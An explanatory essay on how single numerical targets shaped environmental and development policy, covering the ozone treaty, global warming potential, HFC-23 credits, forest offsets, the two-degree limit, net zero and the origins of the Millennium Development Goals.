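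The yearly size of the ozone hole would have made a poor target because it depends partly on the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, reported the seventh-largest in 48 years. Most of the difference came from an unusually strong ring of wind that kept the air over Antarctica cold in 2026. One NASA scientist estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. Governments had limited the chemicals, which they could control, and scientists kept measuring the ozone as a separate check.

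Measurements of the air also exposed cheating. After 2012, atmospheric CFC-11 fell more slowly than it should have if production had ended. Scientists traced at least half of the unexpected emissions to eastern China, and WMO reports that emissions then fell substantially. The unexpected emissions would probably have gone undetected if the treaty had relied only on governments' own reports.

The return forms also had a gap. The Protocol exempted feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products, because its drafters expected factories to lose only about 0.5% of them to the air and to use less of them over time. Their use instead rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, as Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports from a study in *Nature Communications*. In that study, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate typical losses at 3.6% of production and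 calculate that losses on this scale could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

### What the ozone measure left out

Manufacturers replaced CFCs first with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do much less harm to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost none. All three families also warm the climate. The table compares a common refrigerant from each family, using the Protocol's values for ozone depletion and the latest values for warming from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science.

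| | Ozone depletion potential | Warming over 100 years, as a multiple of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 12,500 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,960 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,530 |

The replacements were therefore better for the climate too, tonne for tonne. This was a large side benefit of a target that had nothing to do with warming. WMO estimates that the fall in ozone-depleting gases will avoid 0.5–1°C of warming by mid-century, compared with a world where their emissions had grown by 3–3.5% a year.

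But HFCs had an ozone value of zero, so they added nothing to a country's total and the Protocol allowed any amount of them. As more people bought refrigerators and air conditioners, HFC emissions rose quickly without anyone breaking a rule or falsifying a figure. By 2022 they were warming the climate about as much as the remaining emissions of CFCs and HCFCs combined.

Governments fixed this in October 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which brought HFCs under the Protocol and counted them by their warming effect. Rich countries began cutting their HFC use in 2019. The first group of developing countries froze theirs in 2024 and must cut it by 10% in 2029, according to Refindustry's *UNEP partners assess Kigali delivery ahead of 2029 HFC cut*. WMO estimates that compliance will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

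The repair took almost thirty years, even though the treaty already had a fund, a secretariat and regular scientific reviews. It is also limited, because the amendment counts the gas inside an air conditioner but not the electricity the machine uses. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), from a group that campaigns for faster cuts, argues that more efficient machines could double the amendment's climate benefit.

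### Global warming potential

By 1990 scientists had adapted the ozone ratio to greenhouse gases, with carbon dioxide in place of CFC-11. The **global warming potential** (GWP) of a gas is the heat that one kilogram of it traps over a chosen period, divided by the heat that one kilogram of carbon dioxide traps over the same period:

GWP of gas x over H years = ∫₀ᴴ aₓ cₓ(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ aᵣ cᵣ(t) dt

Here a is the rate at which a kilogram of the gas in the air traps heat, c(t) is the share of that kilogram left after t years, and r stands for carbon dioxide. Multiplying the tonnes of a gas by its GWP gives its **carbon dioxide equivalent** (CO₂e), the amount of carbon dioxide judged to warm the climate as much over that period.

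Ozone depletion potential compares a gas with CFC-11. It needs no time limit because CFC-11 eventually breaks down, so scientists can add up all the ozone it will ever destroy. Global warming potential compares a gas with carbon dioxide, some of which stays in the air for many thousands of years. Its total warming effect keeps growing as the period gets longer, so someone has to choose a time limit.

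The choice of time period matters a great deal for methane, which lasts about 12 years on average. Under the IPCC's current values, from 2021, one tonne of methane from fossil fuels equals 82.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years and 29.8 tonnes over 100. Less than a fifth of the methane remains after 20 years, so most of its warming effect has already happened. Between year 20 and year 100, methane's total warming effect grows by only about a third, while carbon dioxide's more than triples.

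One tonne of methane counts as 82.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years, but as 29.8 tonnes over 100 years. A company that can afford to prevent either one tonne of methane or 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide should therefore choose the methane if it uses the 20-year horizon and the carbon dioxide if it uses the 100-year one. The choice of horizon can't be settled by chemistry, because it depends on how much people care about the next two decades compared with the end of the century.

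The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave global warming potentials for 20, 100 and 500 years and warned that none of these periods had any special significance. Governments chose 100 years at the Kyoto climate conference in 1997 without giving a scientific reason, and the IPCC said in 2013 that there was none. The middle value was perhaps the easiest to agree on. Keith Shine, one of the scientists who wrote the 1990 chapter, called in 2009 for a "retrial" of the measure. By then national inventories, laws and contracts used it, and in 2018 governments kept the 100-year horizon for reporting under the Paris Agreement.

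A single figure also hides how differently methane and carbon dioxide behave when emissions are steady. If a country keeps the same number of cattle for decades, their methane breaks down about as fast as they produce it, and the extra warming nearly levels off. A power station that burns the same amount of coal every year keeps raising the temperature. New Zealand, where farm animals produce a large share of emissions, set a separate target for their methane in 2019. Critics suspected this was partly a favour to farmers, and a separate target can be lenient.

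### Kyoto's basket and the case for a common unit

The Kyoto Protocol limited emissions of carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide, sulphur hexafluoride and two families of industrial gases. Industrialised countries promised to cut their combined emissions to at least 5% below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. Each country had a single limit in CO₂e and, unlike under the Montreal Protocol, could trade off cuts across the whole list of gases.

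The argument for a common unit was that it made cutting emissions cheaper. Suppose a country has to cut 100 tonnes of CO₂e. A landfill can capture up to 80 tonnes' worth of methane at €5 a tonne, and a cement works can cut carbon dioxide at €40 a tonne. If the government orders each to cut 50 tonnes, the total cost is €250 + €2,000, or €2,250. If it sets only the total and lets the two firms trade, the landfill will cut 80 tonnes and the cement works 20, at a cost of €400 + €800, or €1,200. The climate benefit is the same, at least by the 100-year measure. The money saved could pay for further cuts, and officials never have to find out which firm can cut emissions more cheaply.

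This is a strong argument, and most economists accept it. It depends on the tonnes being alike, and making them alike took a lot of work. *Pacifying uncooperative carbon* (Liu, 2018) examines how people had to "pacify" greenhouse gases before anyone could trade them. *Making things the same* (MacKenzie, 2009) studies two parts of that work, how different gases are converted into one unit and how accountants have tried to decide what a permit to emit is.

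The scientists' conversions have wide margins of error. The IPCC gives its 100-year figure for methane as 29.8 plus or minus 11, so the true value could plausibly be 20 or 40. Traders can't use a range, so they work with the central figure. Governments fixed Kyoto's values in advance, so methane counted as 21 throughout the treaty's first period, even though researchers kept revising the values.

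Accountants had less success agreeing on how companies should record their permits. In late 2004 an international standards committee told companies to record permits as assets and their duty to hand them over as a liability. Companies objected that the rule could value the two differently, making their profits fluctuate for no good reason. The standard-setters withdrew the rule within months, and companies continued to use several methods. The European Union's carbon market opened in 2005 despite the dispute.

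MacKenzie ends by suggesting that environmentalists get involved in the politics of how such markets are designed. The trade in HFC-23 soon showed how much the design could matter.

### HFC-23

HFC-23 is a waste gas from factories that make HCFC-22, the refrigerant in the table above. Most factories in developing countries released it. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, a project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of CO₂e it prevented, and companies in rich countries could buy the credits to meet their limits. The mechanism used a GWP of 11,700 for HFC-23, so a factory that burned one tonne of it earned 11,700 credits.

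By estimates at the time, burning the gas cost about €0.20 per credit, or some €2,300 per tonne of HFC-23. At a fairly typical price of €10 per credit, that tonne brought in €117,000. The lawyer Michael Wara calculated in *Nature* in 2007 that the HFC-23 credits expected by 2012 would be worth €4.7 billion and that destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Factories could earn nearly twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. Nineteen of them produced about half of all the credits the mechanism issued in its early years.

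The mechanism's rules were meant to stop factories from making extra waste to earn credits. Only existing factories could take part, and the rules limited their credits according to their past refrigerant production and a fixed ratio of waste to refrigerant. Factories still had an incentive to produce waste up to those limits. Lambert Schneider, a German researcher who examined the factories' monitoring records in 2011, found that some generated less HFC-23 in periods when they could not earn credits for it.

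The clearest evidence comes from Russia, where a related scheme covered one HFC-23 project and two for sulphur hexafluoride. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in *Nature Climate Change* in 2015 that all three projects raised their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the extra gas. This was an example of Campbell's law, since the managers changed production to improve the figure. Burning the extra gas did nothing for the climate, but the credits allowed the companies that bought them to emit more. In 2011 the European Union, by far the largest buyer, decided to ban HFC-23 credits from its market starting in 2013.

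The trouble was that buyers paid the price of cutting carbon dioxide for HFC-23 cuts that cost about a fiftieth as much, and measured those cuts from a baseline that the sellers could push up. The exchange rate was not to blame. A tonne of HFC-23 traps thousands of times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide, and IISD, a Canadian research institute, gives a later 100-year value of 14,800, which would have earned the factories even more. The common unit also led buyers to some very cheap cuts, as economists had said it would, in a gas that few politicians had heard of. Measurements of the air suggest that global emissions of the gas fell for a few years after the projects began. The Montreal Protocol's fund could have paid the factories' actual costs, as it already did for other gases, and saved almost all of the money.

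After the credits ended, China and India, the main producers, reported that their factories were destroying nearly all of their HFC-23, yet measured emissions reached a record in 2018. WMO found global emissions up to eight times as large as expected. NRDC, an American environmental group, dates the clear gap between reports and measurements to around 2014 and cites studies that attribute 20 to 50% of it to eastern and northern China. Nobody has fully explained the rest. According to the Ozone Secretariat, governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 discussed the gap again and encouraged one another to share their measurements voluntarily.

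### Fossil carbon and forest carbon

The common unit treats a tonne of carbon dioxide from a burning tree the same as a tonne from a power station, because the two are chemically identical. In *The commensurability of carbon*, an anthropological study of carbon as a measure of value, Dalsgaard (2013) notes how odd it is to own "air" at all. Opponents of forest credits make a more practical objection, that forests store carbon less securely than coal deposits do. Coal stays in the ground for millions of years unless somebody digs it up, whereas carbon moves constantly between forests and the air, and a fire, a beetle infestation or a new landowner can release a forest's carbon within a few years. A company that burns coal and pays to protect a forest therefore adds carbon to this cycle permanently, in exchange for a promise to keep some of it in the forest for a few decades.

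Sellers of forest carbon credits usually set some aside as insurance against losses such as fire. In 2022, Grayson Badgley and colleagues found that wildfires had used up at least 95% of the credits California had reserved for a century of fire losses in less than ten years.

Forest credits also have the baseline problem that spoiled the HFC-23 trade. A project earns credits for the trees that people would otherwise have cut down, and nobody can observe how many that would have been. Developers commonly predicted the number by projecting past deforestation rates in a nearby region they had chosen themselves.

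Thales West and colleagues tested these predictions in *Science* in 2023. They studied 26 projects in six countries, including Peru, Cambodia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For each project they built a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of unprotected areas whose forest loss had closely matched the project area's before the project began. They used later forest loss in the control to estimate what would have happened without the project. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Eighteen of the 26 had published enough information to compare their credits with the estimated reductions. Those 18 had expected to produce up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the researchers could link only 5.4 million, about 6%, to real reductions.

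Verra, the American organisation that certified most such projects, disputed the method, saying that the controls missed local threats to particular forests. The concern is fair, since a road or a mine can change one district without affecting a similar one. In 2022 another team, led by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño, compared 40 projects with matched patches of forest and found 47% less deforestation inside the projects during their first five years. The two results differ less than they seem to, because most of the forests in the second study were already losing few trees, so halving the loss saved only a small area. A project can also slow deforestation and still claim many times more credits than it has earned. Verra has since replaced its rules, and developers no longer choose the baseline.

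Better baselines would make forest credits more accurate, but even a perfectly measured credit exchanges a lasting addition of fossil carbon for a store that may burn. Plans for net zero (remaining emissions balanced by removals) often rely on that exchange. Governments could keep separate totals for fossil and forest carbon, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs and halons. Companies would then lose some of their cheapest options, and many forests would lose badly needed funding. The European Union accepted those losses when it set up its carbon market, which took HFC-23 credits until 2013 but never took forest credits.

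## The two-degree limit and net zero, 1975 to 2026

Carbon dioxide equivalent let governments add up their emissions, but it did not set a limit. The climate convention they signed in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 committed them to keeping greenhouse gases below the level that would cause "dangerous" interference with the climate, but it did not name that level or explain how to decide what was dangerous. By 2009 most governments had accepted a limit of two degrees Celsius of warming above pre-industrial temperatures, a figure that an economist had first mentioned in passing.

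### From a rough guess to a treaty

In the mid-1970s, the Yale economist William Nordhaus was working out what it would cost to control carbon dioxide. He remarked that warming of more than two or three degrees would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) calls this a tangential point in his papers. Paglia and Isberg's *On Record*, a history of temperature targets, notes that Nordhaus described his estimates of past temperatures as "rough guesses". Randalls's *History of the 2°C climate target* (2010) traces the two-degree figure to rules of thumb that scientists and economists developed in the 1970s. On his reading, Nordhaus used two degrees as a convenient point for his calculations, not as a proposed limit.

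In 1990 researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) proposed limits on sea level rise, carbon dioxide concentration and temperature. They suggested a temperature limit of two degrees, but warned that warming of more than one degree might bring "rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses" and extensive damage to ecosystems. Politicians adopted the two-degree limit and largely ignored the warning.

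The two-degree figure entered politics mainly through Germany. In 1995 the German government's advisory council on global change told the first United Nations climate conference, in Berlin, that temperatures should stay within a tolerable "window" with an upper limit about two degrees above the pre-industrial level. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a physicist on the council, advised the environment minister, Angela Merkel. In 1996 she and the European Union's other environment ministers declared that warming should not exceed two degrees. Schellnhuber has acknowledged that the figure was a politically useful benchmark and that nobody had calculated it as a critical limit.

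American diplomats resisted the two-degree limit for years and reportedly removed it from a draft that Merkel, by then chancellor, proposed for the 2008 G8 summit. At Copenhagen in 2009, world leaders failed to agree on binding cuts but included the limit in the accord they signed instead. They made it a formal commitment at Cancún in 2010. By 2015 more than a hundred countries wanted a limit of 1.5 degrees. In the Paris Agreement that year, governments promised to hold warming "well below" two degrees and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5.

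The starting point for the two-degree limit was never specified. Scientists usually measure warming from the average temperature for 1850–1900 because earlier thermometer readings are too sparse, although factories were already burning large amounts of coal by then. According to Paglia and Isberg, government delegations objected when scientists drafting an IPCC report called those years "pre-industrial", and the label was removed from the draft. The choice of baseline affects how much past pollution counts against the countries that industrialised first.

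### Why temperature was the best available target

In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2015), Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues argued that scientists had not identified two degrees as a safe limit, although many people had come to believe they had. No scientific assessment had ever defended or recommended a particular level of warming. The IPCC describes the risks at different temperatures, but its mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy. Knutti and colleagues saw two degrees as a compromise between what politicians thought they could achieve and what they thought people could tolerate. Some local systems have clear thresholds, but the researchers found little evidence of a single global threshold separating safety from danger.

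They nevertheless concluded that global temperature was the best quantity to target. They wanted a quantity that was easy to explain and clearly related to the harm people hoped to avoid. Scientists also had to be able to observe it accurately, now and in the past, and to understand how human activity changes it. Each of the main alternatives failed at least one of these tests.

| Quantity | In its favour | Against it |
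|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas concentrations | Scientists measure them well | Temperatures keep changing for decades after concentrations level off, and somebody has to combine gases with different lifetimes |
| Heat taken up by the whole planet | It covers the oceans as well as the air | More than 90% goes into the oceans, where records are short, and it has little to do with damage on land |
| Sea-level rise | It affects coasts directly | Seas would keep rising for thousands of years after temperatures had stabilised, by an amount that is hard to predict |
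| Rate of warming | People and ecosystems cope better with slow change | Natural variation swamps it over short periods |

Knutti and colleagues thought that longer-term rates of warming perhaps deserved more attention than they had received. Governments could also have combined several targets, but they would then have had to argue about which to include and how to weigh them.

A temperature limit does not measure the rate of change, most of the heat going into the oceans, or ocean acidification. Seawater becomes more acidic as it absorbs carbon dioxide, which makes it harder for corals and shellfish to build their skeletons and shells. A government could slow warming by cutting methane, or even by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, without doing anything about acidification.

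A global average also does not show the large differences between places. With two degrees of global warming, some areas would warm by as much as five degrees, while local rainfall could fall by a fifth or rise by more than 30%. Extremes increase faster than the average. In the studies that Knutti and colleagues cite, very hot days become about six times as common with one degree of warming and more than twenty times as common with two. A great many people may therefore face intolerable conditions under a limit that is acceptable on average.

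They compared choosing a target to setting one speed limit for all roads, as has Richard Betts, a scientist at Britain's Met Office. The danger of any speed depends on many factors, but a separate limit for each set of circumstances would be unworkable. This is a fair defence of choosing a round number. However, a speed limit applies to each driver separately, while the global temperature depends on the emissions of all countries together. Scientists had to convert the temperature limit into emissions before it could guide anyone's decisions.

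### Carbon budgets and net zero

The conversion turned out to be surprisingly simple. Around 2009 several research groups found that the warming caused by carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the total amount that people have ever emitted, no matter where or when they emitted it. As the gas builds up, each extra tonne traps a little less heat, but the oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of it, and these effects roughly cancel out. Using the IPCC's central estimate from 2021,

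warming from carbon dioxide ≈ 0.45°C × (total emissions ÷ 1,000 billion tonnes)

The likely range for the 0.45 is 0.27 to 0.63.

Any temperature limit implies a **carbon budget**, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming reaches the limit. Warming will continue until emissions fall to zero or removals from the atmosphere balance whatever remains, which is **net zero**, so any limit also requires reaching that point. Both would apply equally to a three-degree limit. When the leaders of the G7 countries called in June 2015 for full decarbonisation within the century, commentators treated it as a major step. Knutti and colleagues pointed out that, as a matter of physics, it followed trivially from the limit those leaders had already accepted.

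The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* puts the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 degrees at 150 billion tonnes. It projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, with 38.2 billion from fossil fuels and cement and 5.1 billion from changes in land use such as deforestation. At that rate the budget would last about three and a half years. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that people could emit 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of staying within 1.5 degrees. Most of the fall since then is due to emissions, although scientists have also revised the budget downwards.

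By the formula above, emissions at the 2026 level add about 0.02°C of warming a year, or about 0.1°C in five years. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) gives the same five-year figure, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

If emissions fell in a straight line to zero, starting in 2027, they would total half the starting level multiplied by the number of years. A budget of 150 billion tonnes would therefore allow 2 × 150 ÷ 43.3, or just under seven years. The table compares this path with two slower ones, and leaves out other gases and any removals after the final date.

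| Path from the start of 2027 | Total, billion tonnes | Warming beyond 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line to zero in late 2033 | 150 | none |
| Straight line to zero at the end of 2050 | 520 | 0.17°C |
| No cuts until the end of 2040, then a straight line to zero at the end of 2050 | 820 | 0.30°C |

A government could describe either of the slower paths as "net zero by 2050", but the one that starts cutting later emits almost 60% more. Politicians can announce a date more easily than a carbon budget, and can much more easily appear to meet it, because they will usually have left office before it arrives. Knutti and colleagues acknowledged that net zero was appealing as a clear goal, but warned that tracking progress towards it remained critical.

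The word "net" allows further delay, because a government can count on future removals to cover emissions it does not plan to cut. New methods of removal, which exclude conventional ones such as planting trees, now take out less carbon dioxide in a year than fossil fuels emit in half an hour. New forests remove far more, but only about half as much as permanent deforestation releases.

### Carbon tunnel vision

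Critics object more fundamentally that carbon was the wrong thing to count, or at least to count alone. In *Carbon Metrics*, an essay from a foundation linked to the German Greens, Moreno, Speich Chassé and Fuhr (2015) ask why governments talk about carbon and hardly ever about fossil fuels. They note that just ninety companies and state industries supplied the products responsible for two-thirds of emissions since industrialisation began. Fossil fuels are also used to make fertiliser, plastics and synthetic clothing, so giving them up would mean changing how people farm and what they eat. Counting tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent turns giving up fossil fuels into an accounting problem, which companies can solve by buying offsets without giving up their business.

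In a preface to the essay, Wolfgang Sachs argues that policy could instead have started by restricting fossil fuel exploration and extraction. He compares carbon figures to headlamps on full beam, which light up the road but make everything beside it darker. The essay itself compares them to calories, since a dieter can eat a whole day's allowance in chocolate and still meet the target.

The negotiations give this argument some support. The Paris Agreement never mentions fossil fuels, and governments did not agree to "transition away" from them until 2023, at a conference in Dubai. But a limit on extraction would also have been a numerical target, and it would have left out deforestation and most farming emissions. A carbon budget doesn't protect oil companies if governments enforce it, since no country could get close to zero emissions while burning fossil fuels at near the present rate.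 The essay is most convincing about offsets, which allow a company to meet a carbon target while continuing to sell oil.

The Cambridge geographer Mike Hulme objects that the number is too far removed from what people care about. His *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous* argues that carbon is a proxy for global temperature, which is a proxy for regional weather, which is a proxy for human well-being, which also depends on many other things. A government that tries only to cut carbon can therefore make people worse off. One of his examples is the carbon tax that President Macron of France abandoned in 2018. In *Morality by numbers?* (2019), Hulme describes how officials in India have increasingly managed forests for the carbon they hold and paid less attention to the people who live in them. He also cites Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain's 1991 complaint that carbon accounts treat the "survival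 emissions" of the poor and the "luxury emissions" of the rich alike.

Hulme would keep carbon figures to complement moral judgement and would place climate policy within the United Nations' seventeen Sustainable Development Goals, so that people could bargain openly over priorities. This would make the trade-offs visible, but a government could nearly always point to at least one goal it was meeting.

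By the early 2020s the complaint had a popular name, "carbon tunnel vision", from a drawing by Jan Konietzko of the Maastricht Sustainability Institute. In *It's time to move beyond "carbon tunnel vision"* (2022), Achakulwisut, Calles Almeida and Arond apply the term to oil and gas companies that use offsets to sell fuel as "carbon neutral". All three wrote for SEI, the institute that had suggested the two-degree limit in 1990. About 18 million Americans live within roughly a mile of an active oil or gas well, and offsets don't reduce the benzene in their air. Sutoris (2024), in *The problem with decarbonization tunnel vision*, adds that the remedies also cause harm, as cobalt mining for car batteries has in the Congo.

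How much a carbon target leaves out therefore depends on how people meet it. Air pollution from fossil fuels kills millions of people a year, so a city that closes a coal plant to cut carbon emissions also gets a large health benefit from cleaner air. If the plant's owner pays for a forest instead, the carbon account may look the same, but people living nearby still breathe the plant's pollution.

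### Did carbon crowd out other concerns?

Veríssimo, MacMillan and colleagues (2014), in *Has Climate Change Taken Prominence over Biodiversity Conservation?*, tested the claim that climate change had drawn attention away from other environmental problems. They searched eight British and American newspapers, a large index of academic journals, and the project databases of the World Bank and the US National Science Foundation, going back to the late 1980s.

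| Share of all articles, papers or funding | Climate change | Biodiversity |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | 0.26% before 2007, 1.38% after | steady at about 0.51% |
| Academic papers, 2010 | 0.49% | 0.35% and rising |
| World Bank funding, typical year | 4.52% | 0.06% |
| NSF funding | rose steadily to 8.11% in 2010 | rose until 2004, then steady at about 0.65% |

Newspaper coverage of climate change overtook coverage of biodiversity in 2005 and kept growing for a couple of years, but biodiversity kept its share. Veríssimo and colleagues also found little sign that biologists were repackaging their work as climate research, since papers on both subjects made up only 0.03% of the total in 2010. The World Bank spent far more on climate than on biodiversity throughout the period, so the later surge of interest in climate cannot explain the spending gap.

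The NSF figures are the best evidence of crowding out, because money for biodiversity stopped growing while money for climate research continued to rise. But the researchers could not show that one caused the other, and their keyword searches would have missed work described in different terms. The data also end before the Paris Agreement and the spread of net-zero pledges. Later signs of neglect prove little about the cause. Anthropocene Magazine (2018) reported that the United Nations' scientific panel on biodiversity cut its 2018 budget by a third as member governments fell behind with their payments. On this evidence, climate change received most of the growth in attention and money but took little of what biodiversity already had.

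According to *Barriers to green inhaler prescribing*, in 2020 Britain's National Health Service (NHS) became the first health system to commit to net zero, with a date of 2040 for the emissions it directly controls, and Parliament wrote the commitment into law in 2022. *Addressing environmental harms in the health sector* (Samuel and Roberts, 2025) examines how the NHS pursues this target. Staff and researchers now use calculators to estimate the carbon footprint of anything from laundry to surgery. They have to decide what to include, often based on which data they can get, and the final figure does not show these decisions. In King's College London's *Is Healthcare's Green Push Missing the Bigger Picture?* (2025), Samuel said that organisations often measure what is easiest to quantify rather than what matters most.

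Samuel and Roberts's main example is the asthma inhaler. Most patients use a pressurised inhaler, whose propellants are HFCs, the replacements for CFCs. These inhalers account for about 3% of NHS emissions. The NHS encourages doctors to discuss a switch to dry-powder inhalers, which need no propellant, but some patients, including young children and people who struggle to breathe in hard enough, can't use them well. Samuel and Roberts cite a life-cycle assessment which found that powder inhalers do less damage to the climate and the ozone layer, but cause more smog, use more fossil resources and release more of the nutrients that feed algae in the sea. They are also harder to recycle.

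This shows that a carbon target can hide other kinds of harm. Samuel and Roberts do not compare the size of the harms, though, and the NHS's switch may well be worth making. Comparing them would mean deciding how much extra algae in the sea is worth a given cut in warming, and critics of carbon accounting distrust putting unlike harms on a common scale in this way.

### What the target achieved

Supporters of the limit reply that it gave thousands of governments and companies something to agree on. Thomas Stocker, then a co-chair of the IPCC, praised it in Carbon Brief's history as pragmatic, simple and easy to communicate. Knutti and colleagues doubted that it had cut emissions but still valued it as a reference point for discussion. By the early 2020s, governments responsible for most of the world's emissions had announced a date for reaching net zero. The goal then spread to suppliers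 through contracts. By 2027 the NHS will require all its suppliers to report their emissions and publish a plan to reduce them.

A target of zero also has the advantage of leaving industries less room to expect an exemption. Until 2019 British law required an 80% cut in emissions by 2050, and every industry could hope that its own emissions would be part of the remaining 20%. That hope became much harder to justify under a net-zero target, though the market in offsets partly restored it.

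A shared limit also lets outsiders calculate how far governments' promises fall short, as UNEP does every year. In October 2026, it found that warming would inevitably pass 1.5 degrees, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The table compares the cuts needed to return to that level by 2100 with the cuts governments have promised.

| Cut from 2025 emissions | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
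| Needed for the lowest possible overshoot | 18% | 45% |
| Pledged | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Global greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, about the same as in 2024. UNEP expects 2.8 degrees of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6 if governments keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). If the target was to stay below 1.5 degrees, it has failed, and projected warming is also well above two degrees.

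The trend has nevertheless improved. In 2015 Knutti and colleagues thought the world was heading for three to five degrees by 2100. The two forecasts use different methods, but the difference is too large for method alone to explain. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 1.7% a year in the decade to 2015 and 0.3% a year in the decade after. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise cause.

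Fossil emissions are expected to fall by about 0.4% in 2026, but this is weaker evidence. The main reason is that the Iran conflict and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz reduced oil use, and the margin of error includes a slight rise. Peat fires and forest damage in South-East Asia will probably push total carbon dioxide emissions to a record anyway.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement the temperature limit caused. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, and many governments cited the Paris goals to justify those policies. But solar and wind power have also spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. China accounts for half of the emissions avoided through renewable energy and electric vehicles, and its government also wanted export industries and less imported oil. The limit probably helped create demand for clean technology, while falling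 prices caused much of the remaining improvement. The limit's main weakness was that no government was accountable for a particular share of the carbon budget.

UNEP has changed the emissions path against which it measures the pledges, because the old one assumed that cuts would begin in 2020. The gap in 2035 would have been 25 billion tonnes on the old path and is 16 billion on the new one, according to UNEP's text in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP published both figures, so readers can see that the difference comes from the change of path rather than from progress.

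The new path lets warming peak at 1.7–1.8 degrees and fall to 1.5 by 2100. Knutti and colleagues had noted in 2015 that nobody had settled whether governments were promising never to cross the limit or only to end up below it. Temperatures could come down if people removed enough carbon dioxide from the air. But extinct species would not return, and a melted Greenland ice sheet might regrow only in a climate colder than today's.

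## Women's rights, poverty and the Millennium Development Goals, 1990 to 2026

The United Nations organised a series of large conferences in the 1990s. One was the Rio conference of 1992, where governments signed the climate convention. Others dealt with children, human rights, population, women, poverty, cities and food. Many campaigners attended, and governments agreed to a long list of promises at each conference. In 2001 a small group of officials turned some of those promises into eight Millennium Development Goals, most with a deadline of 2015. In 2015 governments replaced the eight goals with seventeen.

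### The agendas of Cairo and Beijing

Many governments had treated population as a problem of numbers, and Indian health workers, for example, had quotas of people to sterilise. At the International Conference on Population and Development in Cairo in 1994, women's groups persuaded most of the world's governments to start from women's health and rights instead, and India dropped its quotas two years later. The conference grouped family planning, safe childbirth, sexual health and violence against women under the heading of **reproductive health**, which includes people's freedom to decide whether and when to have children. Yamin and Boulanger (2013), in *From Transforming Power to Counting Numbers*, call this a historic change of approach. Governments still set numerical targets in Cairo, promising to halve maternal deaths from their 1990 level by 2000 and halve them again by 2015, with different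 targets for countries that started from different levels.

The Fourth World Conference on Women, in Beijing in 1995, addressed an even wider range of issues. Its Platform for Action listed twelve areas of concern: poverty, education, health, violence, armed conflict, the economy, decision-making, official bodies for women's affairs, human rights, the media, the environment and the position of girls. Its supporters argued that these areas were connected. For example, building a new classroom will not bring back a girl who left school because her family arranged her marriage.

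The agenda of the Beijing conference was hard to turn into targets. The development scholar David Hulme (2009) notes in *The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)* that it concerned rights and social relations, which are difficult to express as goals, and that the conference did not engage with economists, who dominate the analysis of development policy.

### Who wrote the list

The list of goals began as a response to shrinking aid budgets. In 1995 ministers from the Development Assistance Committee, a group of rich donor countries, wanted something that would win back public support. A small working group had junior officials extract a coherent set of promises from the conference declarations. Britain and Japan preferred a single goal for income. The American delegates objected that "poverty" was an unpopular word at home, and that voters would more readily support getting children into school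 and keeping mothers alive. A longer list would also give most charities a reason to back it. The committee published its goals in 1996, with income first. At the Japanese government's urging, the all-male working group had cut the Beijing agenda down to "progress" towards equality, with a target only for education.

In September 2000, 189 countries adopted the UN's Millennium Declaration, which covered democracy, human rights and violence against women as well as the subjects that became the Millennium Development Goals. Jan Vandemoortele, a UN official, worried that people would soon forget it. He and Michael Doyle, an adviser to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, led a group of experts from UN agencies, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the donors' committee. The group spent about six months drawing up a list of targets from the declaration. In *The MDG Story* (2011), Vandemoortele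 says the group copied the targets word for word because it had no authority to change them. With some exceptions, it took only targets that had agreed indicators and robust data. That rule excluded the quality of education, the affordability of water, and civil and political rights.

Brookings' *Declaration of the MDGs* (2016) counts only ten of the original eighteen MDG targets as quantitative. The goal covering what rich countries should do about aid, debt and trade was much vaguer than the goals for poor countries.

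| Conference agenda | Main target in the 2001 list | Missing from the 2001 list |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive health (Cairo) | Cut maternal deaths per 100,000 births by three-quarters | Contraception, abortion, sexual health |
| Equality for women (Beijing) | Equal school enrolment for girls and boys | Violence, legal rights, armed conflict |
| Poverty (Copenhagen, 1995) | Halve the share of people living on less than about a dollar a day | Inequality, social exclusion |

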